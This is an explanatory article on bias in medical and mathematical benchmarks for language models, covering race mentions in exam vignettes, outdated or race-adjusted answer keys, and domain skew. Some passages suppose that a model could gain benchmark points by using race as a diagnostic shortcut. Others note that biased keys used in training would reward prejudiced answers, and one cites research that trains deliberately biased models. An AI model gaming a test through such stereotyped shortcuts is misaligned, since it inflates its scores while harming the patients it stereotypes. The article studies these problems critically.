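# Societal and domain bias in medical and mathematical benchmarks for language models

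## What is an exam-derived benchmark, and what would make one biased?

An exam-derived benchmark is a fixed set of questions, taken from human examinations or modelled on them, that researchers use to score language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Many of the best-known ones cover medicine or mathematics. Each item consists of a question, its answer options and an official answer, called the answer key. Many medical items open with a vignette, a short story about a patient. A model's score is normally the percentage of items it answers in agreement with the key.

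Exam questions suit benchmarks because they are plentiful, they come with agreed answers, and most people think they know what a good exam result means. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 38.2% drew on human exams or other pre-existing sources. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% of the studies relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Medical exam questions reflect their writers' choices about who falls ill, with what, and which answer is right, and the people who turn them into a dataset add choices of their own.

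### From the exam writer to the leaderboard

One item from MedQA, the benchmark that medical papers use most often, describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain when urinating. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but the culture is negative. The test-taker must pick the most likely cause from four options, and the answer marked correct is *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium.

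Alaa and colleagues note that decades of observing human candidates have shaped the official United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The origin of MedQA's American questions is less certain. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, included both real and mock exam questions, and they list three exam-preparation websites as the sources for the American part. Later papers often call these USMLE questions, but many are probably practice questions in the style of the exam, and Jin and colleagues describe no trial of them on human candidates.

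The team then scraped the websites and removed duplicates. To stay within fair-use rules, they shuffled the options and deleted one wrong answer at random from every American and mainland Chinese item, leaving four options. This raised the expected score from blind guessing from 20% to 25%, and some items must have lost their most tempting wrong answer. When Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options in MedQA, every model's accuracy fell as the options increased.

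Filtering can change a test's subject matter as well as its difficulty. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) built *MedMCQA* from Indian medical entrance exams and wanted only questions that a model could answer from text. They removed questions with images or tables, and any question containing a word from a hand-made list that included "graph", "map" and "India". Whatever the reason for listing "India", this filter will tend to remove questions about disease in India.

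To score a model, an evaluator shows it the vignette and the options, asks for a letter, and uses software to compare that letter with the key. In early runs for *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that models could choose the right option and still lose the mark because they had formatted the answer badly. Command R+ scores 2.65% on the public *MedQA* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models. This is far below what guessing would score, and Vals AI reports that the model struggled to answer in the required form. The evaluator then averages the marks across all the questions. The question about the man back from Cancun is one of 1,273 in the American test set, so it contributes about 0.08 of a percentage point to a score that readers take as a measure of medical knowledge.

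### Five widely used datasets

MedQA has American, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese parts, which differ in question type as well as language. Jin and colleagues classified 100 items from each part. Patient cases made up 98% of the American sample, 25% of the mainland Chinese and 31% of the Taiwanese; the remaining items each tested a single piece of knowledge.

MedMCQA draws on two Indian exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, which medical graduates take to enter specialist training. Its test set consists of AIIMS questions going back to 1991, while its much larger training set comes from mock tests and online practice series. The questions average about 13 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 117 in the American part of MedQA.

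MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is a general test of 57 subjects, from astronomy to law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources. Medical evaluators use only a few of the subjects. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024), for example, used those on anatomy, clinical medicine, genetics and biology. Another MMLU subject, Professional Medicine, consists of USMLE questions, so MMLU and MedQA partly test models on the same kind of exam.

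GSM8K does not come from an exam. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, paid contractors to write word problems in the style of school exercises, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Contractors could start from questions generated by GPT-3 or use them unchanged. Other workers then re-solved every problem, and the team repaired or discarded any with conflicting answers. A further check of a subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of its problems.

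MATH collects problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) sorted them into seven subjects and five difficulty levels in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Software checks only the final answer against the key and accepts equivalent ways of writing the same number.

| Benchmark | Items in total | Items in the test set | Form of answer |
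|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, United States | 12,723 | 1,273 | one of four options |
| MedQA, mainland China | 34,251 | 3,426 | one of four options |
| MedQA, Taiwan | 14,123 | 1,413 | one of four options |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | 6,150 | one of four options |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 15,908 | 14,079 | one of four options |
| GSM8K | about 8,500 | about 1,000 | a number |
| MATH | 12,500 | 5,000 | a short final answer |

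### Construct validity and four ways to lose it

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure, such as clinical reasoning or mathematical problem solving. Construct validity is the degree to which the test score is evidence about that construct. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles in their review offered any evidence of construct validity for their own benchmark.

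Alaa and colleagues tested whether accuracy on MedQA carries over to real cases. They took the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic hospital for ten physicians' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the plan. Then they compared models' accuracy on the exam questions and on the matching cases. GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28% and Llama 3 from 54% to 48%, so the model that did better on the exam did worse on the real cases. When GPT-4 answered an exam question correctly, its accuracy on the matching cases was still only 29%. The experiment is a proof of concept with older models, but it gives good reason to doubt that MedQA scores carry over to a ward. It can't establish why, because the real cases offered no answer options, GPT-4 often gave no answer at all, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common.

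A benchmark is biased only if it is systematically skewed, so poor validity alone is not enough. The skew can enter an exam-derived benchmark in four ways, illustrated here with invented items.

*A 58-year-old white man has crushing chest pain and is sweating. What is the most likely diagnosis?* This question is fine by itself, but if nearly every heart attack in the benchmark happens to a white man, the score gives little information about how a model handles the same illness in anyone else. This fault is called skewed representation, and it can't be detected from any single question. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) found that it was widespread.

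A test question can be unfair if it includes content irrelevant to the construct, the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics test might ask: *A baseball team is losing by four runs. With the bases loaded, its batter hits a home run. By how many runs is the team losing now?* The sum is four minus four, but the solver has to know that a home run with the bases loaded scores four, which helps people who grew up with baseball and hinders people who did not. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives a more ordinary example: the language of a mathematics test can be a barrier to some students and not to others. ETS, which produces the TOEFL and GRE tests, points out that irrelevant content need not favour anyone. A clumsy sentence that slows every test-taker equally makes the measurement worse but not unfair.

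*A 30-year-old woman has had sudden chest pain and breathlessness since a long flight yesterday. What is the most likely cause?* Suppose the correct answer according to the key is a panic attack, but for the same story about a man it is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The prejudice is in the answer key rather than the wording, and a test-taker who reasons well about the woman is marked wrong.

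A dentist should know which permanent tooth usually comes through first, but questions like this become a problem if they fill a large part of a test whose score people read as general medical knowledge. Dental questions make up 19.56% of the MedMCQA test set, according to the breakdown in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026). Coverage can also be lopsided in the types of task it includes. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA favours diagnosis over treatment. Bean and colleagues observe that the AIME bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large, awkward numbers.

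Societal bias is a systematic skew in how a benchmark represents or treats demographic groups, cultures or regions. Skewed representation, culturally loaded content and a prejudiced answer key are all forms of it. Lopsided coverage is domain bias, a mismatch between the subjects or tasks in the benchmark and those people take its score to represent. The two biases can overlap. For example, a medical test with few questions on tropical disease has a gap in both its subject matter and whose illnesses it covers.

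### A biased test is not a biased model

A benchmark's bias lies in its items, its answer key and what people claim the score shows, and it is there before any model takes the test. A model's bias lies in its behaviour. For example, it might recommend weaker pain relief for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same fracture. Either bias can occur without the other. A benchmark with no Black patients could give that model full marks, and a model that suspects a clot in the woman who has just flown would lose a point because the key is biased. The worst case is when the model and the key share a bias, because the error then counts as a correct answer and raises the score.

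Neither a low score nor a gap between groups is enough to show that a test is biased. An item may legitimately be hard because the medicine is hard. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American body for testing specialists, defended this position after a request that the University of California stop using admissions tests. In *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), NCME cites the profession's own standards, under which a difference between groups should prompt closer scrutiny for bias but does not by itself show it. NCME also attributes the gaps to unequal schooling. The statement offers no data for that claim, but the point about bias does not depend on it. Newsom (2025), in course notes on psychological measurement, explains that a test is biased when groups score differently although their standing on the construct should be the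 same. Exam boards therefore compare test-takers of equal overall ability, a method called differential item functioning.

A gap in scores between two countries' exams is not enough to establish cultural bias. In MedQA's first results, from 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried scored 70.1% on the mainland Chinese items and 36.7% on the American ones. But three quarters of the mainland Chinese sample asked for single facts, while nearly all the American items were long patient cases. The systems searched textbooks for relevant passages, and found no useful evidence for 68% of a sample of American items, compared with 4% for the mainland Chinese. The models and textbooks also differed. These differences could account for much of the gap, so the two scores alone cannot establish that the benchmark favoured Chinese medicine.

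### Where scores stand, and what still depends on the datasets

MedQA scores are now close to the ceiling. In April 2026, Vals AI ranked OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. It has since archived the benchmark and stopped running it on new models, saying that almost all recent releases exceed 95%, although its own table lists GPT 5.2 at 94.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.06%. The top nine models are within half a percentage point of one another. Vals AI used a random sample of 2,000 MedQA items, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points at these scores, so the order among the nine means very little. Wrong answer keys on 1% of items could move a score by a full point, twice the gap between first and ninth place.

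The benchmark still separates better from worse among smaller models. On the same leaderboard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.61% and GPT 4.1 Nano scored 68.22%. Warner and colleagues compared 61 models across 30 medical benchmarks in 2026, and the mean scores were 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA.

The datasets are also used for training, where a ceiling on the test score makes no difference. GSM8K and MATH each reserve about 7,500 problems for training. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 1,000 items each from MedQA and GSM8K to help train systems that estimate whether a model's answer is right, then tested those systems on MedMCQA and MATH, among other sets. Eight of the benchmarks that Warner and colleagues assembled come with training splits, and the team offers them for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. A prejudiced answer key in such a set would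 distort measurements and also reward the model for giving prejudiced answers.

Some researchers alter existing exam questions to test models for bias. Vals AI had GPT 4o insert racial stereotypes into its MedQA questions, in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and compared accuracy with and without them. Two models, o1 and Llama 3.1 70B, did significantly worse with the stereotypes for all five racial groups tested. Vals AI says that proving bias would need more comprehensive testing, and its published example shows why. The altered question describes a tired 71-year-old Black woman as seeming hostile, and a model picks the wrong blood test after reasoning partly from skin colour and diet. But the model also treats her level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver and bone enzyme, as normal at 100 units per litre, while the official answer depends on that level being high. The mistake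 may be due as much to how the model interpreted this laboratory value as to race.

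## How do medical exam questions portray patients?

Vals AI deliberately added racial stereotypes to MedQA questions, while researchers in medical education have studied how unaltered exam questions describe patients. Real licensing questions are confidential, so most of this work covers practice questions, medical schools' own exams and teaching cases. Two of the main studies concern the USMLE, which has three Steps. Step 1 tests the science underlying medicine, and Step 2 Clinical Knowledge tests patient care.

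### How often a question names the patient's race

Ripp and Braun (2017), in *Race/Ethnicity in Medical Education*, read all 2,211 questions in a popular Step 1 practice bank. They recorded each mention of a racial or ethnic group and judged whether it was routine description or central to the question. Race or ethnicity came up in 455 questions (20.6%), and 85.8% of the mentions were of White people. Based on the percentages, Hispanic people were mentioned only three times in the whole bank.

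*Race, Ethnicity, and Immigration Status in a Medical Licensing Educational Resource* (Cerdeña, Jaswaney and Plaisime, 2021) screened the 3,537 questions in a UWorld practice bank for Step 2 of the USMLE. More than 90% of medical students use UWorld's banks for at least one part of the exam. Only 123 questions (3.5%) mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or immigration status, either in the question itself or in the explanation that users read after answering. Black people had the largest share of the racial and ethnic mentions.

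| Group | Share of mentions, Step 1 bank | Share of mentions, Step 2 bank |
|---|---|---|
| White | 85.8% | 15.1% |
| Black | 9.7% | 40.4% |
| Asian | 3.2% | 15.8% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Native American | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| Other groups | none | 15.1% |

The Step 2 article gives the number of mentions of Black people as 49 in its text and 59 in its table. The percentages above are based on the table, whose figures add up.

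Cerdeña and colleagues report that both banks come from UWorld. They suggest that the fall from 20.6% to 3.5% may reflect a difference between the two exams or a deliberate effort to remove race from the questions. Such an effort could also explain the change in which groups are named. If editors delete "white" from hundreds of vignettes where it makes no difference, most of the remaining mentions will help to answer the question.

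Medical schools' own exams also usually leave out the patient's ethnicity. *Diversity Audit of Medical School Examination Questions* (Marjadi, Chiavaroli and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,566 questions from 2018 exams at one medical school in Australia and two in Europe. Of the 1,537 questions that included a patient, 93.9% stated whether the patient was male or female and 89.4% gave an age, but only 7.2% stated ethnicity. Socio-economic status appeared in 0.5% and disability in 0.1%, and none mentioned the patient's religion.

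Sex balance is easier to check because nearly every vignette states the patient's sex. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* (Lee, Gilliland and colleagues, 2022) compared 278 teaching cases from the University of North Carolina with the published results for 983 cases from the University of Minnesota, some of them exam questions. Men outnumbered women by 526 to 416 in Minnesota and by 146 to 127 in North Carolina, though the North Carolina gap could be due to chance. Since many diseases are more common in one sex, it is better to compare the cases with the patients who have each disease than to expect an even split. By that comparison, the Minnesota cases included too few women with high blood pressure, heart attacks and heart failure.

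Images can be skewed too. *Assessment of Skin Phenotype Representation in a Popular Medical Licensing Educational Resource* (Cerdeña, Jaswaney and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of the same Step 2 bank, classified 1,251 photographs and illustrations by skin tone. It counted 1,127 images of light skin, 47 of medium and 47 of dark, a ratio of 12 to 1 between light and darker skin. The three counts fall 30 short of the total, too few to change the overall pattern. The bank illustrated 32 characteristic skin findings, all of them at least once in light skin, and had no image of skin cancer in darker skin. This skew matters most for benchmarks that include images, which the text-only MedMCQA does not.

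### When a mention becomes a clue

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 vignettes, only 20 mention race. All 20 describe a Black patient, and ten of them concern sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. A test-taker who sees the word "Black" can therefore put the chance of sickle cell disease at 50% before reading any symptoms. That is about 150 times the chance in a clinic where one in 300 Black patients has the disease.

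The ten sickle cell questions may all be sound. The disease is more common in people of African ancestry, and all ten answer keys may be correct. But the test hardly ever identifies a patient with appendicitis, asthma or a broken wrist as Black. If the writers identified another 180 patients with complaints like these as Black, the share of Black patients with sickle cell disease would fall to 10 in 200, or 5%, without any change to the sickle cell questions.

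A language model could score higher by using this pattern. If sickle cell disease were one of the four options in all twenty questions, a model that always chose it would get ten right, twice as many as expected from random guessing. In the clinic, always diagnosing Black patients with sickle cell disease would be wrong for 299 out of 300 of them.

The Step 2 bank shows signs of this pattern. Cerdeña and colleagues classified the role of each mention of race or immigration status. In 55 of the 123 questions, the mention was a clue to the right answer. For instance, one patient who becomes breathless on exertion is described as Black, which is meant to suggest long-standing high blood pressure. In 15 questions, the mention pointed to a wrong answer. In one of these, doctors give a Black man with a cough steroids for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, but he has a fungal infection, and the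 steroids make it worse. In another 22 questions, the mention was purely descriptive, and in 16 of those the patient was White.

These categories involve judgement. The two coders' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third coder settled the differences. Where each group was mentioned is less open to interpretation, and it supports the same reading. When a question named a White patient, the explanation seldom mentioned race. The odds of being mentioned only in the question, rather than in both the question and the explanation, were nearly ten times as high for White people as for others. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 38, but even the low end is a clear difference.

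Immigration was also used as a clue to disease, in 17 questions. In seven of those, the region where the disease was supposed to be common was as broad as "Latin America, Africa, or Asia". A few explanations recommended different care by race, in one case through a heart-risk formula that adjusts for race.

The Step 1 evidence is less clear. Ripp and Braun reported that race was central to the clinical decision when patients were not White, and that these patients had a narrower range of diseases. Yet Lee and colleagues cite the same study as finding that 412 of the 455 questions mentioned race with no clear relevance to the question, the answer or the teaching point. Both can be true if most of the 412 were routine descriptions of White patients. But race mattered in only the remaining 43 questions, while other groups were mentioned roughly 67 times, so race was probably not decisive every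 time a non-White patient appeared.

Cerdeña and colleagues also checked whether the clues helped users answer correctly. The bank shows what percentage of users chose the most popular answers, and they found no significant link between the share who answered correctly and whether race was a clue, a distraction or plain description. This is weak evidence that clues don't work, because questions differ so much in difficulty that a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 123. A better test is to give students the same question with and without the patient's ethnicity.

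### An experiment with 267 students

Mohan, Pishia and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of ethnicity information in single best answer questions*, tested final-year students at Imperial College London on practice questions with and without the patient's ethnicity. They made two versions of a set of 200 five-option questions. One version stated the ethnicity in odd-numbered questions and the other in even-numbered questions, so half the students read "a 62 year old man" where the other half read "a 62 year old Indian man". The researchers assigned the ethnicities at random, in proportion to London's population. Four doctors then checked the questions, and wherever an ethnicity changed the correct answer, the team drew another. Five questions were unsuitable, which left 195 for analysis.

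Mentioning the patient's ethnicity made almost no difference to the average score, which was 79.8% with it and 80.3% without, a gap well within chance. It also barely changed how well the questions separated stronger students from weaker ones: the average correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the whole exam was 0.20 with ethnicity and 0.21 without.

Students took 1.6 seconds longer on questions that stated the patient's ethnicity. The label added 1.7 words on average, which should take about half a second to read, so Mohan and colleagues suspect that the label also made students think harder. Over a 200-question exam, the delay would add up to five or six minutes.

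The researchers argue that the average hides effects in opposite directions. Ethnicity made 98 questions harder and 97 easier, with a typical change of 3.1 percentage points, which they report as statistically significant. But their test compared the easier version of each question with the harder one, so every difference was positive by construction and the result was bound to be significant. With about 133 students per version, chance would produce a typical change of 2.5 to 3 points, so most of the 3.1 points is probably noise.

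The same caution applies to the two questions singled out. One asked how to treat high blood pressure, and students did 11 points better when they knew the patient's ethnicity, possibly because guidelines recommend different first-line drugs for Black patients. The other described a man who was short of breath and coughing up blood, with fluid around one lung. When he was described as Indian, the share of students who got it right was 9.8 points lower, perhaps because they thought of tuberculosis. Both explanations are plausible, but chance would produce several gaps of this size among 195 questions.

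The experiment shows that an irrelevant ethnic label has little average effect on students' scores. It gives much less evidence about labels that question writers include as clues, because the labels were assigned at random, which broke the link between ethnicity and disease, and doctors removed labels that changed the answer. About half of the labels were also for White patients, for whom strong associations with particular diseases are less likely. The students were unsupervised, and some may have seen the questions before, since they were publicly available.

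### What the licensing programme tells its writers

In response to the criticism, USMLE (2019) stated that race is a social construct with no link to biology or susceptibility to disease, although a patient's ancestry, if known, may be medically relevant. The USMLE programme promised to review all its questions for bias and stereotypes, which it expected to take three to four years. It also began asking candidates after each computer-based exam whether any portrayal had promoted stereotypes. Questions that mention race would now present it as the patient's own description.

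The USMLE program has responded to the charge of bias by saying that its questions measure accurate diagnosis and that candidates earn credit for choosing the correct one. This does not address the problem of clues, because a candidate can reach the correct diagnosis by using a stereotype. Using patients' own descriptions of their race does not solve the problem either, because in the invented test above, "identifies as Black" would predict sickle cell disease exactly as well as "Black" does.

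NBME, which runs the USMLE with the Federation of State Medical Boards, added guidance on patient characteristics to the sixth edition of its item-writing guide. Question writers may mention a characteristic if, for example, it is clinically relevant, makes a wrong option more tempting or helps the exam as a whole reflect the patient population. The mention must not carry a negative stereotype.

In one of the NBME guide's examples, a two-year-old girl has swollen hands and an enlarged spleen, and her family identifies as African American. The diagnosis is sickle cell disease, and NBME suggests giving the family a background in a region where the disease also occurs but fewer people expect it, such as Turkey, Greece or Italy. In another, a man known to have sickle cell disease returns in severe pain a few days after receiving opioids. NBME advises leaving race out because the question already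 gives the diagnosis and the label could reinforce a stereotype about drug-seeking. A third patient has a cough and swollen lymph nodes in the chest, and the label "African American" points to sarcoidosis. NBME advises writers to consider dropping the label, and to drop the question if the symptoms are not enough to identify the disease without it.

This advice would weaken many individual clues. But a clue like the sickle cell one depends on how often the rest of the exam mentions the same group, which someone writing a single question can't see. Aiming for a representative exam could help, because it gives writers a reason to identify patients with ordinary illnesses as Black or Asian. One of USMLE's *Step 1 Sample Items* (2021) has a patient chart for an 82-year-old woman who describes herself as Chinese and has pain in her lower left side, a complaint with no obvious connection to her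 ethnicity. NBME (2021) also announced an advisory panel of doctors to help ensure that questions portray patients fairly and reflect the people candidates will treat. USMLE's committee directory (2025) lists eight members for 2024.

Cerdeña and colleagues likewise want questions to keep race as a description of the patient. They argue that readers picture a patient of unstated race as White, so removing every mention would hide other patients rather than treat them equally. In a language model benchmark, removing race would also prevent models from using it as a clue, but the benchmark could then not test whether a model treats patients of different races alike.

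### From practice banks to MedQA

None of these counts comes from MedQA or MedMCQA. The practice banks are the closest match to MedQA's American questions, which also came from exam-preparation websites. But the share of questions that mention race was 20.6% in one UWorld bank and 3.5% in another, so no single figure can be assumed to hold for a third collection. Cerdeña and colleagues warn that their results don't represent even the Step 2 exam, which the bank they studied is meant to imitate.

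The licensing programme's policy also probably does not protect MedQA. *MedFuzz* (2024), a paper about rewording MedQA questions to test models, holds that NBME's rules on patient characteristics apply to the benchmark because its questions derive from the USMLE. But many of them are probably practice questions, whose writers NBME does not supervise. The timing also makes protection unlikely, because MedQA came out in 2020, within about a year of the announcement of a review that would take three to four years.

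There appears to be no published count of patients' race, sex and age in MedQA or MedMCQA. The closest evidence for MedQA comes from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), who needed vignettes about Asian patients to train deliberately biased models. In *How to train your model organism*, they describe searching about 17,400 questions from MedQA and three similar benchmarks, then adding race to the vignettes themselves because the originals rarely stated it, though they give no figure. On age, *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that only 4.6% of questions across a pool of health benchmarks, not MedQA alone, explicitly concerned people over 65. MedMCQA would need a different kind of count because its very short questions leave little room to describe a patient, and American racial categories are a poor fit for Indian exams.

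MedQA is public, so its mentions of race would not be hard to count. To show whether race is a clue to the diagnosis, the count would have to record the diagnosis alongside each mention. Such clues would probably have little effect on a model's overall score. If MedQA's test set mentioned race as often as the Step 2 bank, about 45 of its 1,273 questions would mention it. A model's score would rise by 0.7 of a percentage point if relying on race turned a wrong answer into a right one on one in five of these. That is more than the half-point between the top nine models on Vals AI's leaderboard, and a model could gain it by reasoning badly about these patients.

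## Can the official answer itself be biased?

The US Preventive Services Task Force, whose advice American doctors widely follow, recommended in 2016 that women at average risk of breast cancer start regular mammograms at 50, and in 2024 it lowered the age to 40. England's screening programme invites women from the age of 50. An exam writer has to choose one answer, and once someone copies the question into a benchmark, that answer stays the same even if the advice changes. MedQA dates from 2020, so a question in it about when to start mammograms would probably have 50 as its official answer. A model would then lose the mark for following current American advice and gain it for following English practice.

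### Answers that go out of date

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, updates its guideline for the most common type of lung cancer four to six times a year. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared the latest NCCN guidelines with MedGUIDE, a 2025 benchmark based on earlier versions. They found that 43.8% of the benchmark's questions on this lung cancer still agreed with current guidance, compared with 92.2% of its questions on liver cancer, whose guideline changes less often.

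The team then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on current guidelines and tested it on MedGUIDE and on SEER-Bench, their own set of 1,992 cancer cases with up-to-date answer keys.

| Questions | Answer key | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, MedGUIDE | mostly current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| Liver cancer, SEER-Bench | current | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| Lung cancer, MedGUIDE | mostly outdated | 32.7% | 23.2% |
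| Lung cancer, SEER-Bench | current | 44.8% | 58.4% |

These results are for the best of four training formats, but all four lowered the score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions. The model's liver cancer score on the same benchmark rose by 19 points, so the training had not simply damaged the model. It probably lost marks on lung cancer for giving newer answers. The two lung cancer rows are not perfectly comparable, because SEER-Bench tests only whether the model can identify the stage of the cancer.

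An outdated key doesn't penalise every model. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the same lung cancer questions. Even if it got every question with a current key right, it must have matched the key on about two thirds of the outdated ones. It may have learned the older guideline, or the wording may have made the expected answer easy to guess. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that eight models also did better against the older answers than the newer ones on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over the years.

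The questions in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) offer the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I do not know", so an evaluator can distinguish outdated answers from other errors.

### Answers that hold in one country

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidised drug or a funded vaccine. Accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. Most questions were repeated with the relevant rule attached, and the models then corrected 684 of 765 wrong answers, so they mostly lacked knowledge of the local rule rather than the ability to apply it. On a few of the 20 questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health, the wrong answers followed the rule for the general population, an older rule or another country's rule. An answer that followed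 another country's rule could be marked correct in that country.

AusClinBench does not come from an exam, and no published study appears to check the same exam question against several countries' guidelines. However, MedMCQA contains a question whose correct answer probably depends on the country. It reads "Sho structured primi gravida has height less than", and the options are 140, 145, 150 and 135 cm. The physician who reviewed it for Medmarks could not tell what it meant. It is probably a garbled question about "short-statured primigravida", meaning a woman short enough for her first pregnancy to count as high-risk. Indian public-health teaching puts the limit at 140 cm, while Indonesia's antenatal programme uses 145 cm, so a well-trained Indonesian midwife could choose 145 cm and be marked wrong.

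### The kidney formula that counted race

Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. An estimate that stays below 60 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) for three months is enough to diagnose chronic kidney disease. The CKD-EPI formula of 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, so 55 became about 64. A White patient with an estimate of 55 could get the diagnosis, while a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result would not.

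The factor had some basis in data, since Black participants in the studies behind the formula had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. But the formula applied that average to every patient labeled Black, and the higher estimate could delay treatment. The developers of the 2021 version refitted the formula without race. The new formula is less accurate, tending to put Black patients' kidney function slightly too low and other patients' slightly too high. Even so, the scientific consensus now rejects the race adjustment, according to *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026). A 2015 exam question about a Black patient with borderline kidney function could therefore have an answer key that was standard then but is wrong now.

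*MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a current benchmark that tests models on 55 medical calculators, still includes a race factor. One of its calculators is MDRD, a kidney formula older than CKD-EPI that multiplies the estimate by 1.212 for Black patients. The question includes an instruction to use "the MDRD GFR Equation for Blacks" if the patient is Black. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) gives a worked answer of 49.7 for a 73-year-old White man. If his notes described him as Black, the expected answer would be 60.2, just above the cutoff for kidney disease. The 2021 CKD-EPI formula gives about 53 in both cases. MedCalc-Bench accepts answers within 5% of the key, so a model that left out the race factor for a Black patient would be marked wrong.

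This key is technically correct because the question asks for MDRD by name, but the benchmark rewards a model for using a formula that doctors should no longer use. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) checked all 55 calculators against the medical literature and had concerns about 16. Current guidelines have replaced four of these, including MDRD, which the United States replaced in 2021.

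The benchmark also needs a race factor for patients whose notes don't mention race. One worked answer, for a 78-year-old man, sets it to 1.0, which treats him as not Black. This resembles the habit that Cerdeña and colleagues described, in which readers picture a patient of unstated race as White.

MDRD accounts for only 20 of MedCalc-Bench's 1,100 test questions, so the race factor can hardly affect the total score. It could matter more in training. MedCalc-Bench has more than 10,000 training questions, and Warner and colleagues used the benchmark in a trial of reinforcement learning. If the training questions include MDRD, as the test questions do, training rewards a model for applying the race factor.

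### The dispute over lung function

In a spirometry test, the patient breathes out as hard as possible into a machine. A reference formula gives the volume expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. A result counts as below normal if it falls in the lowest 5% for healthy people. The GLI-2012 formulas had separate expected values for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. In 2022 researchers produced GLI-Global, a single race-averaged set of formulas, which the main American and European lung societies now recommend for everyone.

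Suppose a Black man breathes out 2.5 litres in the first second, and the lower limit of normal is 2.4 litres by the race-specific formula and 2.6 litres by the race-averaged one (the figures are invented). He is healthy by the first formula and possibly ill by the second, so an exam question that asks whether his result is normal has two possible official answers.

*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) explains why some people would keep the race-specific formula. Average lung volumes differ between racial groups even after adjusting for age, sex and height. If part of that difference is harmless, a race-averaged limit will label some healthy Black people as abnormal. That can keep them out of jobs that require a minimum lung function, such as firefighting. To stop employers from turning away Black applicants, the American workplace safety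 regulator required a race adjustment for cotton workers in 1978.

Critics reply that the lower average may come from pollution, dangerous work and other harms, and that a formula that treats the damage as normal will delay diagnosis. Several studies also found that Black and White people who breathe out the same volume have about the same risk of death. The race-specific formula nevertheless rates that volume as healthier in Black patients.

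How much of the gap comes from harm is uncertain. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using GLI-Global amounts to assuming that social and environmental causes explain 62% of the difference between Black and White Americans, while an earlier study by their group estimated 26.3%. Predicting deaths more accurately is also not enough to show that a formula is better. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's data, a deliberately bad formula that assigned everyone the same expected lung volume predicted deaths better than both formulas, probably because lung volume falls with age and older people are more likely to die.

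The race-averaged key is the better choice for a question about patient care, because the same volume carries much the same risk in either patient, but the case for it is much less clear when the question is about fitness for a job. The question writer can avoid the problem by naming the reference formula.

### When a patient's group belongs in the answer

Removing race from a clinical calculator does not always make it fairer. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi. Two medical societies have kept it in theirs, for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis, because removing it would have reduced accuracy too much, which they considered unfair to underserved groups. A useful check for an exam question is to ask what the patient's group stands in for, and whether the answer would change if the doctor knew that fact directly.

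Sex often matters because of anatomy or pregnancy. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain needs a pregnancy test, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her. If the vignette includes a past hysterectomy, pregnancy becomes extremely unlikely and other causes become more likely.

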